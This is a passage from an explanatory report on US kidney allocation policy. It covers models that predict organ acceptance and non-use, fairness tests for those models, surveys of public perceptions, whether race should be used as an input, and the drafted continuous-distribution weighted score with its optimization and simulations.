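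The criteria for the fast route will determine how many patients are skipped. According to Guan and colleagues, earlier proposals covered donors with a KDPI of 75 or more. That cutoff would include some easily placed kidneys. It would also miss kidneys with a KDPI below 20 that at least three centers had refused for several patients at once before recovery. Ashlagi and Roth describe these as about as hard to place as kidneys with a KDPI of 61 to 85.

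### A model for deciding when to leave the list

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Massachusetts General Hospital that predicts whether a center will accept a kidney for one of the first 100 candidates on the match run. If acceptance is unlikely enough, the model recommends that the OPO consider offering the kidney outside the list order.

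The records offer some support for the cutoff of 100. Of the kidneys that centers eventually accepted, more than 90% were accepted by that point. Of the kidneys still unplaced then, 58% were discarded, compared with 20% of all kidneys at the start of the match run.

The model weighs two mistakes. Keeping a kidney on the list when no one accepts it promptly has a cost of 1. Taking it off the list when someone would have accepted it promptly, and so skipping patients for nothing, has a cost of β, which the user chooses. If *p* is the probability of prompt acceptance, the expected costs are:

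Staying on the list: 1 − *p*

Leaving the list: β*p*

Staying is the better choice when 1 − *p* ≤ β*p*, or equivalently when *p* ≥ 1/(1 + β). Pollack and colleagues set β at 0.5, which makes the threshold two-thirds.

| Chance of prompt acceptance | Cost of staying | Cost of leaving | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.40 | Stay |
| 67% | 0.33 | 0.33 | Equal |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.30 | Leave |

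At this setting, a kidney is offered outside the list order even when it has a 60% chance of being accepted promptly. With β at 2, the threshold would be one-third, and far fewer kidneys would be offered this way. Data can't determine the right β, because it is a judgment about how bad it is to skip patients unnecessarily. The formula also applies the same β whether the OPO skips five patients or 500, and regardless of how long they have waited.

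### When the model decides and when it defers

The researchers used 143,821 kidneys from 2016–2019 and from 2023 to mid-2025, excluding the pandemic years, and held out 21,574 of them for the final test. The recommendations come from two sets of readable rules. One set comes from a single decision tree, and the other contains 80 rules selected from a random forest. A rule might cover all kidneys with a KDPI above 90.5, scarring in more than 20% of the filters and damaged blood vessels.

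For each rule, they measured how often centers had promptly accepted such kidneys and calculated a 99% confidence interval. The rule just described has an interval of 3% to 7%, entirely below two-thirds, so the tree recommends leaving. For one group of kidneys with low KDPI and low creatinine, the interval is 92% to 94%, so the tree recommends staying. Another rule has an interval of 49% to 71%, which includes two-thirds, so the tree makes no recommendation.

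The system acts if both sets of rules recommend the same action, or if only one set recommends an action. If neither does or their recommendations conflict, it defers the decision about the kidney. A person would then decide, but the test used an XGBoost model instead.

| Result | Share of kidneys | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both recommend the same action | 79.4% | 85% |
| Only the tree recommends an action | 7.8% | 57% |
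| Only the forest rules recommend an action | 6.4% | 61% |
| Deferred to XGBoost | 6.5% | 70% |

The rules therefore decided 93.5% of cases. But they did worse on the cases that only one set decided than XGBoost did on the deferred ones, which suggests that the system defers too few cases. Requiring both sets to agree would cut the share decided by rules to 79.4%, but it would also lower the average cost and flag slightly more of the unused kidneys.

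The confidence interval describes a group of kidneys, not a particular one. One rule has an interval of 50% to 66%, so the tree's recommendation to leave the list order is classed as confident, even though centers promptly accepted more than half of the kidneys in that group.

### What flagging more kidneys would mean

The test set included 2,738 discarded kidneys with a KDPI below 85. The system, including XGBoost's decisions on deferred cases, would have flagged 1,920 of them, or 70.1%. Pollack and colleagues estimate that it would flag 43.9% of discarded kidneys of all qualities, or about 3,700 of those that went unused in 2023. The system could save at most that many, since a center must still accept each flagged kidney.

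The model would also have allocated 17% of the promptly accepted kidneys outside the list order, about 2,400 in the test set. Together with the kidneys it flagged correctly, that makes roughly 8,000, or 37% of the test set. In 2024, OPOs allocated 22.6% of transplanted kidneys out of sequence, not counting failed attempts, and the government considered that far too many. At β = 0.5, the model would make bypassing the list more consistent but probably not less common.

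The test is also weak evidence of how the model would perform in future, because kidneys from the same years appear in both the training and test data, and the share promptly accepted fell from 72% in 2016–2019 to 58% in 2023–2025. The researchers excluded donors with a recorded bypass, so they did not test the model on the kidneys that OPOs had tried to rescue. Many rules need biopsy results, which arrive only after some of the available time has passed.

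### Checking the rules against medical research

Because the model's rules are readable, people can check them for harmful patterns learned from past refusals before an OPO uses them. Pollack and colleagues gave 113 rules to an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 and asked it to find relevant literature. The agent chose 18 research papers and two other documents, then recommended keeping 62 rules, sending 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight.

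All eight reversals would keep kidneys on the list. Six concern high creatinine, which can mean the donor had a recent and possibly reversible kidney injury. One covers kidneys with a KDPI of 43.5 or less and creatinine above 3.765. Centers had promptly accepted only about 16% to 53% of these, but the agent cited studies in which transplanted kidneys with such injuries lasted about as long as others.

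That research supports accepting these kidneys, but it is a poor reason to keep them in list order while centers still refuse them. Faster placement is ideal for a sound kidney that most surgeons wrongly avoid, and the reversal could leave such a kidney unused. Pollack and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a similar rule, that acceptance practices would also have to change.

The audit is only a proof of concept. The agent chose its own papers and devised its own criteria, its instructions encouraged it to approve or reverse rules, and no physicians validated the results. Some rules also depend on whether the donor was in California, which reflects local practice more than the kidney itself.

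### Choosing the recipient

The model uses only facts about the donor, so it does not account for how readily the next candidates' centers accept kidneys, how long those candidates have waited, or who would lose a chance at the kidney if the OPO departed from the list order. Pollack and colleagues report no results by race, age or sex. They also leave for future work the question of where to send a flagged kidney, so an OPO could follow the model perfectly and still send every flagged kidney to the same few centers. Much of the inequity in today's bypasses arises from the choice of where to send the kidney.

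Ashlagi and Roth suggest ways to place kidneys quickly without open offers. One is to make simultaneous offers to several centers, like the batches that Berry and colleagues simulated. Britain similarly offers such kidneys to all its centers after a few refusals, but it has only 12 centers, so American OPOs would need to make offers to smaller groups of centers. This method would still count waiting time, which should protect many of the Black patients who lose out now. Ashlagi and Roth also suggest giving older patients extra points for kidneys of marginal quality, so that these kidneys reach the people most likely to benefit from taking one soon.

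The planned ban on batched offers could prohibit simultaneous offers, depending on how the OPTN defines a batch. They could still be allowed if the definition targets open offers, but not if it covers any offer made to several centers at once.

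## Testing predictors for unfairness between groups

A predictor that is accurate on average can still work less well for one group of patients than for another, or steer fewer kidneys towards one group. Researchers check for this by comparing its results by race, age or sex. They can use several measures for this, and a predictor that looks fair on one often looks unfair on another.

### Four tests

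These tests apply to a model that flags some offers as likely to be accepted. In the formulas below, ŷ = 1 means the model flagged the offer, y = 1 means the center accepted it, and A is the patient's group. The model passes a test if the test's formula gives the same value for every group.

| Test | Value to compare | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all offers flagged | P(ŷ = 1, given A) |
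| Equal opportunity | Share of accepted offers flagged (true-positive rate) | P(ŷ = 1, given y = 1 and A) |
| Equalized odds | True-positive rate, and also the share of refused offers flagged (false-positive rate) | The formula above, and P(ŷ = 1, given y = 0 and A) |
| Calibration within groups | Share accepted among offers with a predicted chance of s, which should equal s | P(y = 1, given score s and A) |

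*Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues, 2025) sorts tests for unfairness between groups into three families. Independence requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, as in demographic parity. Separation requires this only among people with the same outcome, as in equalized odds. Sufficiency requires people with the same prediction to have the same outcome rate in every group, as in calibration.

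### Why one model cannot pass them all

Suppose a model labels each offer as likely or unlikely to be accepted. In both patient groups, centers accept 60% of the offers labeled likely and 10% of those labeled unlikely, so the predictions are equally reliable for both. Overall, centers accept 30% of offers for group A and 20% for group B. The last column shows an attempt to reduce the difference between the groups by relabeling 200 of group B's unlikely offers, picked at random, as likely.

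| | Group A | Group B | Group B, 200 more flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accepted by centers | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Flagged and accepted | 240 | 120 | 140 |
| Share of all offers flagged | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of accepted offers flagged | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Share of refused offers flagged | 22.9% | 10.0% | 32.5% |
| Share of flagged offers accepted | 60% | 60% | 35% |

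The original model passes the calibration test but fails the other three. The adjustment achieves demographic parity, but a flagged offer now has a 60% chance of acceptance in group A and only 35% in group B. To match group A's true-positive rate of 80%, the model would have to flag 600 of group B's offers, including 55% of those that centers refused.

This conflict follows from simple arithmetic. Let p be the share of offers that centers accept, t the true-positive rate, f the false-positive rate and v the share of flagged offers that centers accept. For each offer made, the model produces pt correct flags and (1 − p)f wrong ones. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is also (1 − v)/v, so:

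f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

If v and t are the same in both groups but the acceptance rate p differs, the false-positive rate f must differ too. With v at 60% and t at 80%, f would be 22.9% for group A and 13.3% for group B. All three measures can match only if the groups have equal acceptance rates or the model never predicts acceptance for an offer that is refused. Telukunta and colleagues cite two 2017 papers on such conflicts, by Alexandra Chouldechova and by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues.

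The acceptance model by Martinez and colleagues is a real example.

| | Women | Men | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all offers accepted | 1.20% | 0.85% | 0.99% | 1.00% |
| Share of accepted offers flagged | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Share of refused offers flagged | 0.040% | 0.017% | 0.029% | 0.018% |
| Share of flagged offers accepted | 35% | 34% | 26% | 40% |

The model's flags are nearly as likely to be correct for women as for men. Because centers accept more offers for women, the model could not also have had equal error rates for both sexes. Centers accepted offers for Black and White candidates at almost the same rate, so the fairness tests barely conflict for race, and that conflict doesn't explain why the model was worse for Black candidates on every measure.

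These comparisons rest on a few hundred flagged offers in each racial group, at a cutoff that missed more than 98% of acceptances. The gap could be quite different at a cutoff that an OPO would use. The finding that the model identified no acceptances for children is even weaker. Centers accepted only about 100 offers for children in the test year, so even at the adult rate the model would have identified only one or two.

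### Which test suits which decision

When a model chooses who gets a kidney, being selected is the benefit, so a sensible first check is demographic parity, which means equal selection rates across groups. But a gap in selection rates isn't automatically unfair, because under the present rules a group whose members have spent longer on dialysis should be selected more often. Parity also doesn't check which members of each group are selected. A model could select well in one group and at random in the other and still pass.

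Equal opportunity, which requires equal true-positive rates across groups, suits a predictor that an OPO uses to skip candidates. The worst mistake in that use is skipping someone whose center would have accepted the kidney, and the true-positive rate falls as such mistakes become more common. Overall accuracy can stay high despite them because centers refuse nearly every offer.

Calibration within groups matters most for the forecasts of waiting time and death that surgeons see in DonorNet. If the software predicted a 10-month wait for patients of every race, but Black patients actually waited 15 months, surgeons would refuse kidneys for them too readily. Demographic parity would be the wrong requirement, because candidates with many antibodies do wait longer and surgeons need to know that.

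The first comparison for forecasts of non-use is between groups of donors. A false alarm can lead an OPO to take a kidney off the list that someone near the top would have received. Black patients receive about half of the transplanted kidneys from Black donors, so a higher false-alarm rate for those donors would probably harm Black patients more than others.

All of these tests except demographic parity depend on the recorded outcome. For acceptance and non-use, that outcome is a decision by transplant centers, which may have been wrong. Suppose group B should have had 300 acceptances, like group A, but centers wrongly refused 100 of those offers. A model that flagged 160 of the 200 recorded acceptances, and none of the wrongly refused offers, would pass equal opportunity with a rate of 80%, but its rate measured against the right decisions would be 53%. It could also pass calibration, since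 a forecast of 20% would match the record.

Demographic parity would still reveal a gap in this case, but not whether bias or a medical difference had caused it.

These tests can also miss errors in patients' records. Telukunta and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians wrongly label women on dialysis as frail more often than men. If a surgeon refuses a kidney because of that label, the mistake affects both the model's input and the recorded outcome, so a comparison by sex may not detect it.

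### Choosing between two recipients

How long a transplanted kidney lasts is a better outcome to test against, because no surgeon decides it. In *Paired Recipient-based Evaluation of Survival Prediction for Deceased Donor Kidney Transplants*, Matsuura, Nemati and colleagues (2026) trained five survival models on 111,518 American transplants from 2000 to 2016. Most donors' two kidneys go to two different people, so they then tested how often each model correctly predicted which recipient's kidney would last longer.

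The models ranged from a form of regression to neural networks. They used only facts known before surgery, including age, body mass index, sex, race and the number of tissue mismatches. Kidneys that were still working when the recipient died did not count as failures.

The records showed which kidney had lasted longer for 11,952 of the 55,759 pairs. All five models picked that kidney about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Simple rules did nearly as well. Always choosing the older recipient was right 57% of the time, choosing by race alone 55%, and choosing the recipient with fewer tissue mismatches 53%.

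Matsuura and colleagues estimate that the models' choices would add about two years of kidney function per transplant compared with tossing a coin. They warn that the gain over the present system would probably be smaller.

They then checked demographic parity by race. A coin toss would select every group 50% of the time.

| Share selected | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
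| Coxnet (regression) | 68% | 30% | 56% | 65% |
| DeepHit (neural network) | 66% | 32% | 54% | 63% |
| DeepSurv (neural network) | 75% | 30% | 57% | 64% |
| N-MTLR (neural network) | 71% | 30% | 56% | 64% |
| Random survival forest | 63% | 31% | 57% | 64% |

Every model selected White recipients about twice as often as Black recipients, a very large gap for models that were wrong in four pairs out of ten. The gap arises partly because a model always selects the person whose kidney is predicted to last longer, even when the predicted difference is small.

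The study doesn't report equal opportunity, although its data would allow it. The test would count how many Black recipients the models had picked among those whose kidneys outlasted their partners'. A low figure would mean the models failed to pick Black patients who would have done well, which is harder to defend than a gap in selection alone.

The parity check covered only the pairs with a known winner, in which 39% of recipients were Black, compared with 33% in the full data. Checking parity doesn't require outcomes, so the researchers could have included every pair. Most of the transplants also took place before the 2014 reform. Care after the operation affects how long a kidney lasts. If worse care shortened the life of Black recipients' kidneys, the models would rate later Black candidates lower as a result.

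The choice of outcome also affects which age group is favored. Choosing the older recipient improves the outcome measured in this study because deaths don't count as failures and older people's immune systems tend to tolerate a transplant better. EPTS, which does count deaths, favors younger people. The study doesn't report selection rates by age or sex.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025) ran a similar check on chatbots, which chose recipients for 20 kidneys. When the researchers withheld the details of patients' medical suitability, GPT and Claude picked women and minority patients more often than their share of the candidates would predict. Gemini picked minority patients disproportionately often when it had all the details. With only 20 kidneys, a single choice changes a group's share by five percentage points. Newer models have also replaced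 those tested. The researchers also scored complete rankings, because a model's first choices can be balanced between groups even when its full ranking is not.

### Asking the public

Two papers report how lay people judged kidney predictors. For the first, Telukunta and colleagues recruited 85 people in December 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They excluded eight who had technical problems and two who failed attention checks, leaving 75. Participants saw ten donors, each with ten possible recipients. For each recipient, they saw age, race, sex, EPTS, distance, the Missouri predictor's estimate of the chance of acceptance, and whether the surgeon had transplanted the kidney. They rated the predictor's fairness from 1 to 7, first overall and then between older and younger, female and male, and Black and other recipients.

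The researchers inferred which definition of fairness participants preferred from their ratings, rather than asking them directly. They calculated six fairness measures for each donor's list and estimated the weights that best explained the ratings. Equal accuracy across groups got the most weight for age (0.45), sex (0.48) and race (0.38), and equal opportunity got almost none. Because the predictor did well on equal accuracy, the researchers concluded that the public considered it reasonably fair.

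That verdict only weakly supports the predictor. Its true-positive rates differed by up to 50 percentage points between age groups and 46 between the sexes. Those figures are also unreliable, because each list included only one or two people who had received a kidney. The rates are therefore based on 10 to 20 transplants in total, and chance alone could produce gaps that large.

Equal accuracy is also a poor standard if the accuracy is low, because a predictor that did equally badly for every group would pass. In the ten-patient example discussed earlier, the predictor gave nine patients a better than even chance of acceptance, but only one got the kidney. The researchers counted anything above 50% as a predicted acceptance, so the predictor classified two patients correctly. The six measures also overlap. One of them, as printed, is the share of accepted offers that the predictor missed,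 and equal opportunity compares the share that it correctly predicted, which is 100% minus the share missed.

The second paper, which has a co-author from UNOS, covers DonorNet's next-offer forecast. Telukunta and colleagues probably used the same participants as the first paper, because the recruitment month, number recruited and demographic breakdown are identical. They report keeping 83 people but analyze 75. Participants again saw ten donors with ten recipients each, this time with each recipient's predicted wait for a kidney with a KDPI below 30 and predicted risk of dying before it came. In one list, a 24-year-old man had a predicted wait of six months and a 1% risk of death, while a 78-year-old man had 25 months and 23%.

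The paper measures unfairness by how much two groups' distributions differ. A score of zero means the distributions are identical, and the score has no upper limit.

| | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.09 | 0.13 | 4.10 |
| Separation | 0.30 | 0.23 | 3.66 |
| Sufficiency | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.08 |
| Inferred public rating (1 to 7) | 7 | 7 | 1 |

The ratings in the last row also come from a fitted model, not from averaging people's answers. By these ratings, the public finds the forecast completely fair by sex and race but completely unfair by age. The researchers say the age difference is clinically justified and advise UNOS to explain it better.

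They are right that an accurate forecast of death must differ between a 24-year-old and a 78-year-old. It matters more whether about 23% of patients like the 78-year-old do die before the next good offer. The study cannot test this because its separation and sufficiency scores use the surgeon's decision as the outcome, not the patient's actual wait or death. The surgeons made those decisions in 2021 and 2022, before the national launch in 2023, so few of them can have seen the forecast. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether surgeons respond to it differently for different groups.

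The paper describes the predicted wait as independent of demographics, but one of its inputs is EPTS, which depends heavily on age.

The participants poorly represented the people these tools affect. About 65% were 40 or younger and only 6% were over 60, whereas most kidney candidates are over 50. Hispanic people made up 3.4% of the sample, compared with 18% of the population. The researchers plan separate surveys of surgeons and other groups involved in transplants.

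### Whether race should be an input

The national formulas no longer use race to estimate kidney function or to grade a donor's kidney. Developers can still use race as an input to a machine-learning model, as Matsuura and colleagues did, and there are serious arguments for doing so.

*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) sets out why the economist Charles Manski and his co-authors question four common objections to using race in medical prediction: that race is a social category, not a biological one, that nobody has established a causal link between race and the illness, that using race may worsen inequities, and that many people find it offensive. They reply to the first two that a useful prediction needs only a statistical association, whatever the reason for it.

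Leaving race out of a predictor can also harm minority patients. *A Multi-Step Precision Pathway for Predicting Allograft Survival in Heterogeneous Cohorts* argues that a model that ignores group will best fit the majority, who supply most of its training data. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* argues for separate models by race on the ground that pooled models often underestimate how fast Black patients' kidney disease will progress. A doctor who trusted such an estimate might refer a Black patient for a transplant too late.

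Manski's argument is strongest when the prediction guides a patient's own care, because a more accurate forecast then helps that patient. But in allocation, patients compete for kidneys, so a more accurate forecast that transplants will fail sooner in Black recipients sends the kidney to someone else. It could also perpetuate a disparity if the shorter survival partly reflects unequal care.

Researchers can measure how much accuracy a model loses when race is removed. For the donor index, the loss was small. Matsuura and colleagues ran no version of their models without race, so nobody knows how much of the gap in selection came from that input or how much accuracy the models would lose without it.

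Removing race doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, because other inputs, such as time on dialysis, can reflect the same differences. Removing race also involves an assumption about why groups differ. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) examines lung function tests, which recently moved from race-specific equations to a single averaged one. It calculates that the new equation in effect attributes 62% of the gap between Black and White patients to social conditions, although the developers had not set out to estimate that share.

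The right choice depends on the use, as the invented groups from earlier show. Suppose groups A and B receive equal numbers of offers that differ only in race, and centers accept 30% of the offers for A and 20% of those for B. A model with race as an input predicts 30% for A and 20% for B, while a model without it predicts 25% for everyone.

The model with race is calibrated in both groups, but if an OPO used it to skip anyone with a chance below 22%, group B would get no offers at all. The model without race is wrong for both groups, but its predictions would not separate them. It would also expose the disparity, because the acceptance rate for group B would be five percentage points below its prediction. The model without race is better for deciding who gets an offer or for finding centers that treat similar patients differently, while the model with race is more accurate for telling a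 patient in group B what to expect.

In both cases, researchers need to know patients' race to run the test, so removing race from a model is no reason to stop recording it.

*Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of American organ scores, recommends separating prediction from allocation. Its example is MELD 3.0, the liver priority score, which now includes sex to correct a disadvantage for women. The reviewers found no analysis of whether the score predicts equally well for women and men. They accept that fairness might justify including sex in allocation even if the predictions were equally good for both. Policymakers would then have to defend the extra points for women openly as a choice about fairness, rather than present them as a correction to a forecast.

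### Models without published results by group

Several kidney models have been published without results by race, age or sex, and such models are often poorly tested even for patients as a whole. In *Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival*, Gogna, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reviewed 217 reports on models that predict whether a transplanted kidney will be slow to start working or how long it will last. Excluding five studies of children, 208 of the 212 remaining reports had a high risk of bias, which here means flaws likely to make a model look better than it is.

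Li and colleagues' random forest, which predicts non-use, has no results by donor race, age or sex in the main article. It is worth checking for differences between these groups because, before adjustment, kidneys from female donors in their data had 35% higher odds of going unused than those from male donors, and kidneys from Black donors had 23% higher odds than those in the reference group, which was mostly White. Pollack and colleagues' model that predicts departures from the list order needs the same check because it uses donor demographics as inputs.

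Martinez and colleagues criticize Sapiertein Silva and colleagues for using race as an input to a 2021 model of waiting time without examining what its predictions would mean for minority patients. UNOS's published results from the next-offer pilot are not broken down by group either, and the survey of lay people cannot replace such a breakdown. UNOS could compare predicted waits and deaths with actual outcomes in each group, because the national records already contain candidates' race, age and sex.

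## Replacing ranked categories with one weighted score

Under continuous distribution, the OPTN would drop the numbered classifications and give each candidate a single score for each kidney. The OPTN board approved the idea in December 2018, and a lung score was approved for clinical use in March 2023, according to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*. The kidney committee has also drafted a score, but HRSA stopped work on it in July 2025.

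The draft score has ten parts, which serve five goals: medical urgency, a good outcome after transplant, help for candidates whose biology makes them hard to match, patient access, and ease of placement. Each part has a rating, usually from 0% to 100%, and a weight that determines how much the rating counts:

Score = sum of (weight × rating)

The committee can also adjust a weight to suit the donor, for example by making distance count more when the KDPI is above 85.

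*Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) lists four possible sets of weights, called A2, B2, C2 and D2. The table shows A2 and D2 on a scale of 100.

| Part of the score | Who gets the full weight | A2 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibodies | cPRA of 99.99% or more | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Childhood | Joined the list before 18 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Living donation | Once donated an organ | 9.6 | 9.6 |
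| Medical urgency | Has lost, or will soon lose, access for dialysis | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Blood type | Type with the most candidates per compatible donor | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Distance | Hospital within 50 nautical miles | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Expected survival | EPTS of 20% or less, for kidneys with a KDPI of 20 or less | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| Waiting time | Ten years, with more credit after that | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Earlier liver, heart or lung transplant | Qualifies for the existing priority | 3.2 | 3.2 |
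| Tissue match | No mismatch at HLA-DR | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Some ratings come directly from medical data. Compared with two HLA-DR mismatches, one mismatch was associated with a 10.7% lower risk of kidney failure and no mismatches with a 15.4% lower risk. One mismatch earns 70% of the points because 10.7 is about 70% of 15.4.

### A candidate just outside the circle

In the earlier match run, Ray had been on dialysis for ten years but came last because his hospital was outside the 250-nautical-mile circle. Suppose the hospital is 280 nautical miles from the donor, only 30 beyond the edge. Under the present rules, he still ranks behind every ordinary adult inside the circle, including someone who started dialysis last month.

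The draft score has no such edge. The distance rating falls gradually from 100% at 50 nautical miles to 85% at 250, then faster to 25% at 500. At 280 nautical miles, Ray's rating is 77.8%. The extra 30 nautical miles lower his score by 0.57 points under A2, and about a year and a half of waiting would make up the difference.

Paul has been on dialysis for seven years, has one HLA-DR mismatch and is listed 50 nautical miles from the donor. He and Ray have the same blood type and no antibodies that rule out donors, so their scores differ in only three parts.

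| | Paul, A2 | Ray, A2 | Paul, D2 | Ray, D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 2.73 | 3.90 | 3.57 | 5.10 |
| Tissue match | 0.70 | 1.00 | 2.10 | 3.00 |
| Distance | 7.90 | 6.15 | 5.90 | 4.59 |
| **Total** | **11.33** | **11.05** | **11.57** | **12.69** |

Paul gets the first offer under A2, and Ray gets it under D2. Paul's lead under A2 is only 0.28 points, worth less than a year of waiting. In comments collected for the OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), people from one region questioned whether such small differences mean anything and whether the score might need categories, which would bring back the boundaries it is meant to remove.

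### How the committee chose the weights

The kidney committee began in the fall of 2021 with an exercise in which the transplant community prioritized the competing goals. It also heard from focus groups of patients and OPO staff. The committee turned the responses into a first set of weights, which SRTR tested by simulation in 2022.

Such an exercise can show what people care about, but not how a particular weight will affect who gets transplants. A weight of 10 for children could raise their transplant rate slightly or enormously, depending on who else is waiting. The committee therefore turned to researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who use a computer to search for weights that produce the results the committee wants.

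*Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2024) describes the partnership between the OPTN and MIT. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025) argues that policymakers' analytical tools had advanced little since computer simulation arrived in 1995. The approach goes back to a 2013 method by Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis. The designer chooses the fairness requirements, and a computer searches for the point system that adds the most years of life while meeting them.

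For the latest kidney weights, the committee wanted to minimize deaths on the waiting list, kidney failure within a year, and gaps in transplant rates by blood type, place, race and sex. It also required that children, candidates with type B blood and those with a cPRA of at least 99.9% receive at least as many transplants as under the current rules.

The four sets of weights come from different limits on how much the median distance kidneys travel can rise and how much transplants for candidates in the top 20% of expected survival can fall. A2 allows neither. D2 allows the distance to rise by 25% and the transplants to fall by 3%. B2 and C2 are in between.

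The score does not include a candidate's race, so two candidates who differ only in race would get the same score. The computer looks for weights on other traits, such as waiting time, that reduce the racial gap. People who object to any racial goal in allocation could still object to choosing the weights this way.

The first optimized weights reduced transplants for candidates with a cPRA of 99.9% or more. MIT found that raising the antibody weight from 7% to 44% helped these candidates, but it also gave many more transplants to candidates between 80% and 99%, who already had relatively good access. The researchers then redrew the rating curve so that it rises steeply only above 99.9%. The committee accepted fewer transplants for the 80–99% group to make rates more equal. This reduction probably affects women more than men, because women more often have a high cPRA.

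### What the simulations projected

The simulations use real donors and candidates from past years. For each donor, the software ranks the candidates under the proposed policy, and a statistical model based on past decisions predicts whether each center would accept the kidney.

Temple (2024), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Update, Summer 2024*, reports that four sets of weights (A2, B2, C2 and D2) produced similar numbers of transplants, deaths on the waiting list and early kidney failures in MIT's simulations. Gaps in transplant rates by race and blood type were smaller than under the current rules. Temple describes only "shifts" in the gaps by sex and ethnicity. The geographic gap varied with the weights.

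The small racial gap is encouraging, but the researchers had searched for weights that would make it small, so their own simulation is not an independent test. Trying the same weights on different years, with a different model of acceptance, would provide much better evidence.

Part of the improvement may come from changes to tissue matching. The draft score removes the separate classifications for perfect matches, which probably favor White candidates, and gives points only for HLA-DR. But a full HLA-DR match is worth 5.9 years of waiting under D2, compared with 2.6 under A2 and two under the present rules. D2 could therefore restore some of White candidates' advantage, even though it gives waiting time more weight than A2 does.

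The committee considered matching kidneys to candidates across the whole range of KDPI and EPTS. In simulations, this lowered transplant rates for people aged 35 to 50 and increased kidney failure among older recipients, so the committee kept the present rule on expected survival.

Children gained transplants under an earlier set of optimized weights, but the kidneys they received traveled a median of about 500 nautical miles. Reducing the weight for children from 15% to about 12% cut the median to about 300, while keeping their access at least as good as it is now. The committee kept the weight at 15% because it feared that children would lose transplants.

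### When the acceptance model is wrong

The kidney and pediatric committees suspected that the simulation overestimated how readily centers would accept distant kidneys for children. MIT reran it assuming that no center would accept a kidney from more than 250 nautical miles away for a child. The number of transplants children received and the distance their kidneys traveled were then about the same as under the present rules, so the increases in the first run had depended largely on its assumption about acceptance.

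The same kind of error could also make the forecast for race wrong. Suppose new weights give long-waiting patients at distant hospitals the first chance at 100 kidneys. If the simulation uses a 50% acceptance rate for their centers, it projects 50 transplants for them. If the centers accept only 20, the other 30 kidneys go further down the list after hours of delay, or go unused. Black candidates have typically spent longer on dialysis, so they could lose much of any projected gain.

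Centers may also change which kidneys they accept under the new rules. A surgeon whose patient moves up the list has more reason to decline an offer and wait for a better kidney, and a model trained on decisions under the old rules would not account for this.

SRTR's 2023 simulations also included only donors who had an organ transplanted, so they could not show whether a policy would leave more kidneys unused. *KIPA2024_01 Simulation Analysis Report* (Weaver, Wood and Pyke, 2024) compared eight ways of adding non-use to the simulation, using records from 2020 to 2023. The chosen version allows for differences between centers and treats a kidney as unused after 1,000 offers. It slightly overestimated how many kidneys centers would use, but mostly captured which kinds were more likely to go unused.

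In June 2025, the OPTN committee heard that MIT had simulated 50,000 possible policies, many of which might reduce non-use. However, SRTR's simulation still does not model out-of-sequence placement, so its list order differs from what happens to more than a fifth of transplanted kidneys. It also cannot reliably reproduce time on ice.

Lungs are already allocated by a weighted score. An HRSA representative told the kidney committee that experience with the lung score had shown that any policy will have unforeseen effects, and that the lung committee had since corrected it. OPOs also place some lungs out of sequence, so patients can still lose the priority that the score gives them. Neither point shows whether access to lungs has become more equal by race, age or sex.

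### Changes that could undo the gains

In September 2023, the OPTN board told the kidney committee to design the score to reduce non-use as well. Two of the ideas that followed could work against equity.

One proposal would give extra points to candidates whose centers have a record of accepting similar kidneys. This might place kidneys faster, but it would penalize patients for being listed at a cautious center. Temple reports that the committee feared a cycle in which the same centers keep receiving and transplanting these kidneys, and that it wanted to consult the OPTN's ethics committee.

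The other would reverse the waiting-time scale for hard-to-place kidneys, so that people who had waited least came first. Its supporters call this "dealing from the bottom of the deck." People at the top of the list may refuse a poor kidney because they can expect other offers soon, and long dialysis can make them less suited to it. One study gives the medical argument some support. Patients who received a kidney with a KDPI above 85 before starting dialysis did about as well as dialysis patients who received one scoring 51 to 84.

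But reversing the scale would probably send more of these kidneys to White patients, who more often join the list before starting dialysis. The committee wanted to keep exploring the idea but said such a large change would need broad support.

### Whether weights reveal or hide value choices

The OPTN argues that a score lets people see how much each factor counts. For example, the priority for children is worth about 26 years of waiting under A2 and about 20 under D2, and anyone can object that either value is too high or too low. The current rules also put children ahead of most adults for the best kidneys, but a reader has to find that choice in a list of 43 classifications.

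Under A2, waiting time would often decide between ordinary adults, even though its weight is only 3.9, a tenth of the weight for antibodies. Most of these adults get few or no points for antibodies and none for urgency, being a child or having been a living donor.

The committee also made choices before the search began that readers can't see from the weights. For example, the weight of 4.2 under D2 doesn't show that all four sets had to preserve at least 97% of transplants for candidates in the top 20% of expected survival. That requirement protects a disputed priority that mostly benefits younger adults. One public commenter compared the whole approach to LYFT, the rejected life-years plan.

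The score would still be easier to challenge than the classifications if the OPTN published the limits along with the weights, as Temple's 2025 update does. But the public could not easily check what a different limit would do, because that requires the simulation.

### The pause

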